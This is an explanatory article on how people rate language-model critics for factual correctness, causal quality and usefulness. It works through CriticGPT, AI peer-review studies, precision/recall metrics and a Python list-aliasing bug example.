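# How people rate AI critics for factual correctness, causal quality and usefulness in training

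## What a learned critic is and what people rate

A learned critic is a language model that reads another model's work and describes in words what is wrong with it. The other model is called the actor, and the description is called a critique. The work can be almost anything a language model produces, such as a summary, a proof, code or the record of an agent's steps through a long task. An ordinary chatbot can act as a critic when prompted, but developers also train models specifically for the job.

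Much of the early work came from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to review code. It takes a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. A critique of this kind usually makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong.

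Actor and critic can also be the same model. Researchers often call a critique that a model writes of its own attempt a reflection.

### Critics that write and critics that only give a number

The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving reward. There the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the estimate for language models as

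$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \;\big|\; s_t \,\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that can make later reward count for less. Halfway through an answer, such a critic might output 0.3. That is a forecast, and it moves as the actor improves, because a better actor can expect more reward from the same half-finished answer.

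A standard reward model also gives a number, but it scores the finished answer. Lambert sums up the difference in two questions: "How good is this whole answer?" for the reward model and "How much reward remains from here?" for the value estimate. Neither number comes with an explanation. An actor that receives 0.3 for a program doesn't learn whether the program crashes, runs slowly or solves the wrong problem. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about numerical critics in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* and replace the number with text. Their critic explains how good an action is and why, and refers to what is likely to happen next.

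A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a verdict, for instance that answer A is better than answer B. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that the verdict can be correct even when the critique is unreliable, because there are only two answers to choose from. The verdict and the critique therefore need separate checks.

### What critiques are for

One use of a learned critic is to help human graders. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people miss more flaws as the answers get longer and more technical. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries, those who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more.

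Critiques can also guide a revision. The actor receives its first attempt and the critique, then tries again. In the Minecraft example, the new summary makes clear that the kingdom is in the game. Caddie, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), instead trains a critic to comment while an agent is still working. In one variant, the agent decides when to ask for advice.

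The remaining use is supplying reward for training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to read mathematical proofs, list the problems it finds and score each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They then used the score as reward for the model that writes the proofs.

In reward training, the actor writes several answers to the same question, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version that Lambert describes, the push on each answer is its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose four proofs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the first proof gets a push of +0.5, the last gets −0.5, and the middle two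 get none. (The usual form also divides by the spread of the scores.) If all four score the same, every push is zero and the actor learns nothing from that question.

Critics can be trained the same way, using several critiques of one answer instead of several answers. In both cases the algorithm uses only the score, so it makes whatever raised the score more likely, even when the score was wrong.

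### Three questions for raters

People can judge a critic by whether its critiques are true, whether they name the cause of the failure, and whether they help. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a study of language models that plan actions in simulated homes, human annotators rated a critic's reflections on these three qualities, which the paper calls factual correctness, causal quality and usefulness as a learning signal. The ratings were 98, 95 and 99 percent in the familiar setting and 96, 96 and 95 percent in an unfamiliar one. The critic's task was fairly easy, since it described outcomes it had already observed and the simulator reported whether each action had succeeded. The ratings are also all too close to 100 percent to show whether a critic can do well on one quality and poorly on another.

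Other researchers divide the criteria differently. CriticGPT's raters used separate seven-point scales for whether a critique missed a severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a true but trivial complaint), and whether it contained a fake problem (one that does not exist). In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had annotators put each error that a critic flagged into one of three classes: "spot on", "correct location but poor reasoning", or "should not have flagged". These classes cover factual correctness and part of causal quality, but not usefulness. The grading prompt in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more, including whether a reflection identifies the decisive actions, fits the known outcome, mentions only steps that occurred and gives concrete advice. But it requires a single grade from 0 to 3, so a reflection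 graded 1 could be vague, miss the decisive step or contain something invented.

The question "Does it help?" can refer to revision gain or learning gain. Revision gain is how much better a revision turns out with the critique than without it. Learning gain is how much the actor improves after training with the critic's output. A critique can produce revision gain without learning gain.

### One bug, five critiques

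A short Python function is enough to separate the three questions. McAleese and colleagues use it to illustrate how they collected data. The function should return `n` separate empty lists, and the original version does:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor then changes the last line to insert a bug:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For `n = 3` both versions print `[[], [], []]`, so a quick test doesn't reveal the bug. But if a program then adds the number 5 to the first list, the original gives `[[5], [], []]` and the changed version gives `[[5], [5], [5]]`, because the changed version made one list and returned three references to it.

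Here are five invented critiques of the changed function:

- Accurate critique: "`[[]] * n` repeats one list n times. A change to one element therefore shows up in all of them. `[[] for _ in range(n)]` repairs the function."
- Nitpick: "The name `n_lists` is too vague."
- Fake problem: "The function crashes when n is 0. It should reject that input."
- Wrong reason: "The fault is in `[[]] * n`. It produces one list too few. Multiplying by n + 1 gives the right number."
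- Lucky fix: "The fault is in `[[]] * n`. It makes the inner lists read-only. `[[] for _ in range(n)]` repairs the function."

| Critique | Is it true? | Does it name the cause? | Does it help a revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critique | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nitpick | Yes | No | No, the bug stays |
| Fake problem | No | No | No, it breaks a case that worked |
| Wrong reason | Only about the line | No | No, it adds one more reference to the same list |
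| Lucky fix | About the line and the fix, not the explanation | No | Yes |

A rater who checks only for truth gives the nitpick full marks, although it omits the one fault that matters. The lucky fix gets full marks if the rater checks only whether the revised code works, even though its explanation is false (Python has no read-only lists). The false explanation does no harm to this function, but an actor trained on many such critiques could learn a mistaken rule about lists and apply it where it has no ready-made fix. An actor that follows the fake problem's advice will make the function worse, because it will refuse `n = 0`, for which it now correctly returns an empty list.

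The table has no critique that names the cause and still fails to help. The accurate critique would be an example if its last sentence were deleted and the actor were too weak to work out the repair, because it would still be true and name the cause, but the revision would fail. Conversely, a critique that gives the wrong reason can help if a strong actor ignores the arithmetic, looks at the line in question and sees the real fault. Because the result depends on the actor, the last column describes an actor that simply does what the critique recommends.

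In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) define a critique's usefulness partly by how the actor responds. A useful critique targets a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the targeted aspect improves. When they gave identical critiques to smaller and larger actors, the larger ones followed the critiques more closely and improved more. Calling a critique useful therefore makes little sense without specifying the actor.

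### Precision and recall

Yes and no are too coarse for critiques that contain several claims. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, split each critique into its smallest self-sufficient pieces of information and count them. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true. Recall needs a reference critique, an account of the faults that serves as the standard, and is the share of the reference's claims that the critique covers. A third number, F1, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is high only if both are:

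$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the list function, the accurate critique is the reference. It makes three claims: the same list is repeated n times, a change to one element shows up in all of them, and the other expression fixes the function. The table counts each sentence as one claim, and we assume that the function's name is vague. The last two rows combine two critiques into one.

| Critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
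|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critique | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Nitpick | 1/1 | 0/3 | 0 |
| Fake problem | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0 |
| Wrong reason | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| Lucky fix | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| Accurate critique plus nitpick | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Accurate critique plus fake problem | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |

A critic can get perfect precision by writing only nitpicks, and high recall by listing every fault that might conceivably be there. F1 guards against both, but it doesn't measure usefulness. For example, the lucky fix gets an F1 of 0.44 and leads to perfectly good code. All three metrics also count a remark about a security hole as much as one about spelling.

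Researchers define precision in different ways. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines it as the number of points that match the human reference, divided by all the points in the critique. Under this definition, the accurate critique plus the nitpick scores 3/4 instead of 4/4, because the reference doesn't mention the name. Penalizing nitpicks may be welcome, but the same penalty applies when a critic finds a serious fault that the human missed.

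Li and colleagues start instead from a list of key points that a good critique should cover, and label each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts,

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}.$$

In the earlier example of the accurate critique plus the fake problem, if the three reference claims are the key points, the critique matches all three and its precision is 1. The invented crash isn't counted because it concerns none of the key points. Under the other two definitions, precision is 3/5. A high precision score is therefore evidence of truthfulness only if every claim in the critique was counted.

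Recall has its own problem because it depends on how much the reference contains. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write their reference critiques, which averaged about 7 claims each. Critiques from the language models they tested averaged about 8, and human-written ones only 3.3. A person who names only the one fault that matters will probably score badly against a reference that long, even if its other claims add little.

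McAleese and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" more loosely. A precise critic makes individual claims that are likely to be true, and a critic with good recall is likely to catch a given bug. They found a tradeoff between the two. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and fake problems, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. They could not say which balance is best for training, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training, which was too expensive.

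## Factual correctness of critiques

A critique is factually correct if the faults it reports exist and it describes them accurately. Some raters also call a criticism incorrect because it is unclear or too harsh, which makes critics look much less accurate.

### What counts as a factual error

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies factual errors in reviews of scientific papers, where the critic can be a person or a model. In one example, a reviewer complains that a result is hard to reproduce because the authors tested their method only on Gopher, a language model that isn't publicly available. The complaint would be reasonable if its premise were true, but the reviewed paper also reports results with OPT-6B, which is publicly available.

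Song and colleagues count a comment as factually wrong if the reviewer misreads the paper, says something is missing when it is there, makes a claim the paper gives no basis for, or summarises the content wrongly. They don't assess the importance of a concern, which they treat as a matter of judgment.

The false part of a comment is often an unstated assumption. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" can't be false because it is a question, but a reviewer who asks it usually assumes that the paper tests no others. A rater has to state such assumptions before checking them.

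Raters also have to check whether a false claim is the critic's own or quoted from the work being criticized. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model to flag invented statements in peer reviews and ran it on 13,803 human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The study then inspected 200 of the flagged passages and found that some were false alarms in which the reviewer had only quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

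One of CriticGPT's critiques helps to separate factual correctness from other qualities. The function under review should open a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`, and it checks this by looking at how the path begins:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

According to CriticGPT's critique, a user could get around this check with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file). Both claims are correct. For instance, the path `/safedir2/secrets.txt` passes the check because it begins with `/safedir`.

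The objection is also significant, because the task explicitly forbids access to other directories. CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which is true, but nobody had asked for a function that writes. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated the severity of its other points. A critique can be correct and significant without giving evidence. The path above would have been good evidence for the main objection, but CriticGPT gave no such example. Completeness concerns the faults that a critique leaves out, so a rater can't judge it by checking only the claims the critique makes.

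A critique can also identify a bug correctly but suggest a poor fix. CriticGPT recommended the Python function `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so it would reject paths in `/safedir2`. But it doesn't follow symbolic links, so a link could still bypass the check.

### Whole critiques or single claims

The simplest way to rate a critique is to accept or reject all of it. In *MuseCritic* (2026), music experts rated model-written critiques of songs this way, judging mainly whether they were factually accurate and free of unsupported claims. Three experts reviewed each of 100 critiques. At least two of them accepted 96 critiques, and all three accepted 82. In the 14 cases where only one expert dissented, it's impossible to tell from the votes which claim that expert objected to.

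Whole-critique ratings also depend on length. Suppose each claim a critic makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A critique with $n$ claims is entirely true with probability $0.95^n$, which is 86% for three claims and 66% for eight. A critic that makes more claims per critique therefore looks less truthful, even if each claim is just as reliable. This affects CriticGPT's ratings, because the raters reported only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, not how many.

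An overall quality score has a different weakness, which is that a fake problem and an omission can lower it by the same amount. Sun and colleagues provide an example in a study where two postgraduate students labelled the claims in 100 human-written and 200 model-written critiques, and a third student checked their work. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so we can learn little about today's critics from the results.

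| Critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 85.4% | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| Model-written | 71.1% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

Human and model critiques scored equally well on F1, but about 29% of a typical model critique was false, compared with 15% of a human one. The human critiques left out somewhat more. A reader who plans to act on every comment would therefore prefer the human critiques, though one who can easily discard false alarms might prefer the model critiques. (The F1 column averages the scores of individual critiques, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.)

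Precision also counts all claims equally, so it can hide a serious mistake. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a sentence says that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and a model has to work out which one is injured. It wrongly answers "Kevin". The critic model, Vicuna-33B, calls the answer correct and asks only for a clearer justification. Five of the critique's seven claims are true, so its precision is 71%, even though it is wrong on the most important point, whether the answer is correct.

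Labelling critiques claim by claim is also laborious, so Sun and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a meta-judge, a model that rates critiques in place of a person. It correctly judged whether a claim was true or false 88 to 89% of the time. A student who hadn't worked on the original labels got 86 to 90% right on a sample. For model-written critiques, F1 scores based on GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.89 with those based on human labels. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single grade from 1 to 7, its grades had a correlation of only 0.39 with the human-label scores. This comparison favours the claim-level method because the human-label scores were also F1 scores. A single grade might reflect things that F1 ignores, such as Vicuna's failure to notice the wrong answer.

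Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, dealt with unequal importance by giving different errors different penalties. Their method, MultiCritique, divides a critique into pieces that each describe one flaw, and puts every piece into one of seven categories:

| Problem with the piece of feedback | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| It criticises something that has no flaw | 5 |
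| It describes the flaw inaccurately | 4 |
| Its suggested revision is unreasonable or introduces an error | 4 |
| It assigns the flaw to the wrong criterion | 2 |
| It misjudges the severity of the flaw | 1 |
| Its suggestion is reasonable but wouldn't improve the answer | 1 |

Human annotators chose the error categories and their penalties, but GPT-4 assigns errors to the categories. It receives critiques of the same answer from four models, so it can use one model's correct feedback to recognise another's mistake. A critique's total is the sum of its penalties. One fake problem counts as much as five misjudged severities, which seems sensible. But there is no penalty for omissions, so an empty critique would get a perfect total of 0.

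Song and colleagues follow a stricter rule, according to which a comment is only as good as its weakest premise. A language model first rewrites the comment as up to six explicit premises, without reading the paper. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability $p_i$ that each premise is true. The score of the comment is the lowest of these:

$$s = \min(p_1, \ldots, p_k)$$

If a comment's premises score 0.97, 0.94 and 0.12, the comment scores 0.12, the lowest of the three. The average would be 0.68, which would make a comment with a false premise look fairly safe.

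The method was tested on 9,267 review comments about 217 papers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment with a factual error gets a lower score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing scores 50%. On reviews of language-processing papers, the cheaper model scored 50% when it judged whole comments and 63 to 64% when it judged premises. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on whole comments at two to four times the cost. Breaking comments into premises clearly helped the cheaper model, but neither approach is close to reliable. The errors are ones that expert reviewers made, and the evidence against an error can be anywhere in a long paper.

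### Code with known bugs

When McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT in 2024, they expected contractors to have trouble rating critiques of ordinary code. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, and may not notice that a critique missed something important. Many answers contain no serious bug, so there is little for a critique to find.

The researchers therefore had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and this description served as the reference. To keep the bugs subtle, they ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

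The contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure":

- Does it point out the known bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it compared with the other three?

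The researchers mostly used the answers to compare critiques within a group of four. If one critique gets a 2 for completeness and another gets a 1, the first ranks higher, even though both are poor. People are more consistent when they compare items side by side than when they rate each one separately on a scale. Even so, raters agreed much more about the known bug than about nitpicks and fake problems.

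Training used the contractors' last answer, their overall ranking. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The separate answers about omissions and fake problems were useful for evaluation, but the training signal combined them into one number.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on the natural bugs and in more than 80% on the inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. According to McAleese and colleagues, the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular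 libraries or because the bugs were hard.

CriticGPT's critiques contained fake problems much more often than human critiques did, although less often than those of ordinary ChatGPT. Raters preferred CriticGPT anyway. They had been instructed to favour accuracy, completeness and brevity in the overall rating, and they apparently gave more weight to the bugs it caught than to the ones it made up.

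In another experiment, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone and contained fewer fake problems than CriticGPT's own. But raters preferred the edited critiques to human ones in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones in 63%, so removing fake problems did not visibly improve the overall rating.

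CriticGPT also came with a search method for choosing between completeness and accuracy. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, which forces it to find something to comment on. It samples four such critiques, keeps the two with the highest reward model scores, and extends each of them in four different ways by forcing another quotation. After four rounds there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ candidates. The program picks the one with the highest value of

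$$r + \lambda k$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $k$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a score of 1.0, and another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

A larger bonus $\lambda$ favours completeness over accuracy, and the search lets developers change this balance without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT used a medium setting and quoted about four passages per critique. Without the search, it wrote shorter and more careful critiques, which on natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer false claims at a given level of completeness than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of $\lambda$.

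McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

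The critic found real errors that people had overlooked, but comparing the 24% with the 6% makes it look somewhat better than it is. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The contractors in the first group had also just read an argument against the answer, and a convincing fake problem could have swayed them. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem either wasn't real or didn't matter much.

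There are other reasons not to generalise too much from these results. Inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of errors that were rare among the inserted bugs. The programs were short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines. In a separate test on difficult competition problems, the critiques didn't noticeably help people choose the correct program.

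### Expert ratings of peer reviews

A known bug only lets us check whether a critique found that bug. Someone who knows the subject well has to check the critique's other claims. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to do this. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them in *Nature Communications*.

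Some reviews were the official human ones, and the others came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews there.

The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
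2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is correct and at least marginally significant, is there enough evidence for it?

With this order, raters don't have to judge how important a nonexistent fault is. The later ratings cover only the criticisms that passed the earlier steps, so a reviewer who makes many false claims can still score very well on significance.

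Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best human reviewer, as chosen by the scientists. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 53.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 50.2%, which isn't clearly different from the best human. The worst human reviewers averaged 36.2%.

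The raw counts show where the differences come from. (They include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them.)

| Reviewer | Criticisms | Correct | Correct and significant | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 |
| Worst human | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 |

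About 13% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, about twice the 6% rate of the best human reviewers. The other two models had error rates of 15% and 17%. But 68% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were significant, compared with 53% for the best humans, so a larger share of all its criticisms were both correct and significant. If the scientists had given only an overall rating, it would have favored GPT-5.2 and hidden its higher error rate.

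The comparison isn't entirely fair to the human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and were told to report only significant ones. Human reviewers had no such limit and made about nine on average. Pointing out a typo counted against them, because such a criticism can't be rated fully positive. A reviewer who lists only a few major points should end up with a higher share of significant ones, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. Unlike CriticGPT's raters, the scientists knew which reviews came from AI. They also had no training in applying the criteria.

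The study also defined "incorrect" broadly. The scientists were supposed to choose it if they had even a slight doubt about any part of a criticism's main point, or if that point wasn't clearly stated. Song and colleagues later reviewed these ratings and found that many of the rejected criticisms were errors of judgment rather than of fact. GPT-5.5 sorted the errors using the scientists' written reasons, and two of the researchers checked 178 cases. Under their narrower definition, only 2.5% of the human and AI comments contained a factual error.

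Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints from scientists about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was ignorance of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to let others reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The critic had described the paper accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion. Another 46 complaints were about excessive demands.

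The AI reviewers' third most common weakness, with 37 complaints, is wrongly claiming that something is missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation for this correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute such factual errors to the length of the material. When an agent has read more than fits in its context, it replaces the earlier parts with a summary and loses details. Other complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated each other or wrote long reviews without a concrete recommendation.

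The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, mostly for tedious work such as checking statistics and reading code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (95% confidence interval 16 to 35%) had no match in any human review of the paper, with GPT-5.4 doing the matching. Of these unmatched criticisms, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also made. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less often highly significant. A metric that counts every point missing from a human reference as an error would therefore penalise mostly valid criticisms.

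Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review, so a single human review is a very incomplete list of a paper's faults. A single AI reviewer covered a similar share, but the AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than the humans did, so adding a second and third brings in fewer new points than one might hope.

Because 469 hours of expert time are hard to get, Kim and colleagues also built an automated version of the study, PeerReview Bench. A model, the meta-judge, replaces the scientists and applies the same criteria to reviews of 78 papers. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that the meta-judge rates as fully positive. Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. GPT-5.4 had 94% precision but only 27% recall, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 75% precision and 38% recall.

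In a preliminary check, the models that Kim and colleagues tried as meta-judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But for the AI reviewers that appear in both parts of the study, the share of fully positive criticisms is quite different:

| AI reviewer | Scientists | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
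| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark used a newer version of the agent software and a slightly smaller set of papers, which might explain part of the gap, but the meta-judge is probably too generous, at least to some reviewers. Kim and colleagues themselves say it is too lenient with technically detailed criticisms. The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grows from 10 percentage points to more than 35. A precision of 94% on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that scientists would approve of 94% of the criticisms.

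### Planted errors in papers and in critiques

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted 357 errors into real papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as contradictions between sections, with three degrees of severity. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign in a minor term, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units don't match.

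The researchers also gave the AI reviewers a copy of each paper without planted errors, to see how often they would report problems that didn't exist. These copies could still contain the original authors' mistakes, so the researchers couldn't count every criticism as false. They used a panel of models to check criticisms of citations and general matters, and computer algebra and short programs to check mathematics and numbers.

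The share of planted errors that a reviewer caught depended heavily on the model and often on the prompt. On the astrophysics papers, the results were as follows:

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 81% of the errors in the machine learning papers. Misrepresented citations were the hardest to detect in astrophysics, where the model caught only 18% of them. A critic that can't look at the cited paper has to rely on what it learned in training. Skepthical, a system by Zubeldia and colleagues that retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47%.

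For most of the systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of fake problems. These rates are lower than the error rates in the *Nature* study, but the two aren't comparable because Zubeldia and colleagues first had a model pick out the clear claims and drop those that were tentative or open to interpretation. That step would probably have removed many of the criticisms that Kim's scientists rejected as too harsh. The researchers also used models to determine which planted errors a review had caught, and they compared their pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper.

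Human raters make mistakes too, and planted errors can help measure them. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers inserted errors into an AI judge's evaluations of teaching videos, then had experts review the evaluations. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. They also objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Experts on scientific papers may be more or less accurate than this, but their mistakes can distort the error rate they report for a critic. Suppose a critic makes 100 criticisms and 5 are false. Experts with the same accuracy would reject two or three of the false ones and nine or ten of the true ones. They would report an error rate of about 12% instead of 5%, and most of the criticisms they rejected would be correct. If 40 of the 100 were false, they would reject only about 26, making the critic look better than it is.

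## Causal quality of critiques

Causal quality is how well a critique identifies what made an attempt fail, and why. A critique can be true in every detail and still not explain the failure. Causal quality is harder to check than factual correctness because it depends on what would have happened if the attempt had gone differently.

### Place, reason and consequence

A critique that explains a failure identifies a place, such as a line of code or a step in an agent's run, and what is wrong there. It also implies that the attempt would have succeeded without the fault. Critics often leave this claim unstated, but without it a critique only lists possible improvements.

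Suppose a function should return `n` separate lists but contains the line `return [[]] * n`. An accurate critique identifies this expression, explains that it repeats a single list, and implies that the function would work if the lists were separate. Another critique might locate the bug correctly but give the wrong cause, such as that the expression produces one list too few.

The complaint that the name `n_lists` is vague is causally idle, even if true, because renaming the function everywhere would not stop the lists from changing together. Idle complaints are harder to spot when they sound serious. For example, a critic could correctly object that the function silently returns an empty list when `n` is −1. Some programmers would want an error message there, but the original version did the same thing and worked, so this behaviour can't explain why the new version fails.

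A cause of failure also doesn't have to be anyone's mistake. Pisupati and colleagues came across a data-science task that asked for average prices without saying how many decimal places to give. The agent rounded to two places, and the benchmark marked the answer wrong because its own solution had all the digits. The rounding made the difference between passing and failing, but it was a reasonable choice, and the fault lay with the task. (To avoid such cases, the researchers dropped every task that two strong models solved less than half the time.)

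Raters therefore need a way to record that the agent wasn't to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reviewed 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. In the other 88, researchers marked every step that contributed. People seem to find it fairly easy to judge broadly what was to blame. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators agreed closely when they sorted failures on software tasks into categories such as agent failure and task defect.

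### But-for causes and failures with two causes

The simplest test of a causal claim is whether the attempt would have succeeded without the error. If so, the error is a but-for cause. The repeated list passes this test because the function works once the lists are separate. A clearer name would not fix the function, so the vague name is not a but-for cause.

The test breaks down when two errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose an actor believes the critique with the wrong reason and adds one to the number of lists:

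```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * (n + 1)
```

The function now has two errors. A test calls it to get three lists, adds 5 to the first, and checks that the result is `[[5], [], []]`.

| Repair | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | `[[5], [5], [5], [5]]` | No |
| Correct number of lists | `[[5], [5], [5]]` | No |
| Separate lists | `[[5], [], [], []]` | No |
| Both | `[[5], [], []]` | Yes |

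Fixing only one of the errors isn't enough, so neither is a but-for cause of the failure. Yet together they must cause it, since nothing else is wrong with the function. A rater who applied the test strictly would have to treat an accurate critique of either error as no more relevant than the complaint about the name.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of "actual causation" that handles such cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) summarises it as follows: an event has an actual cause if there is some counterfactual context in which the cause is different and the event doesn't occur. A rater may therefore imagine changing something else first, and then apply the but-for test. If the function already returned the right number of lists, separating them would make it pass, so the repeated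 list is a cause of the failure. The extra list is also a cause, by the same reasoning. Changing the name doesn't help in any of these situations, so the name is still not a cause.

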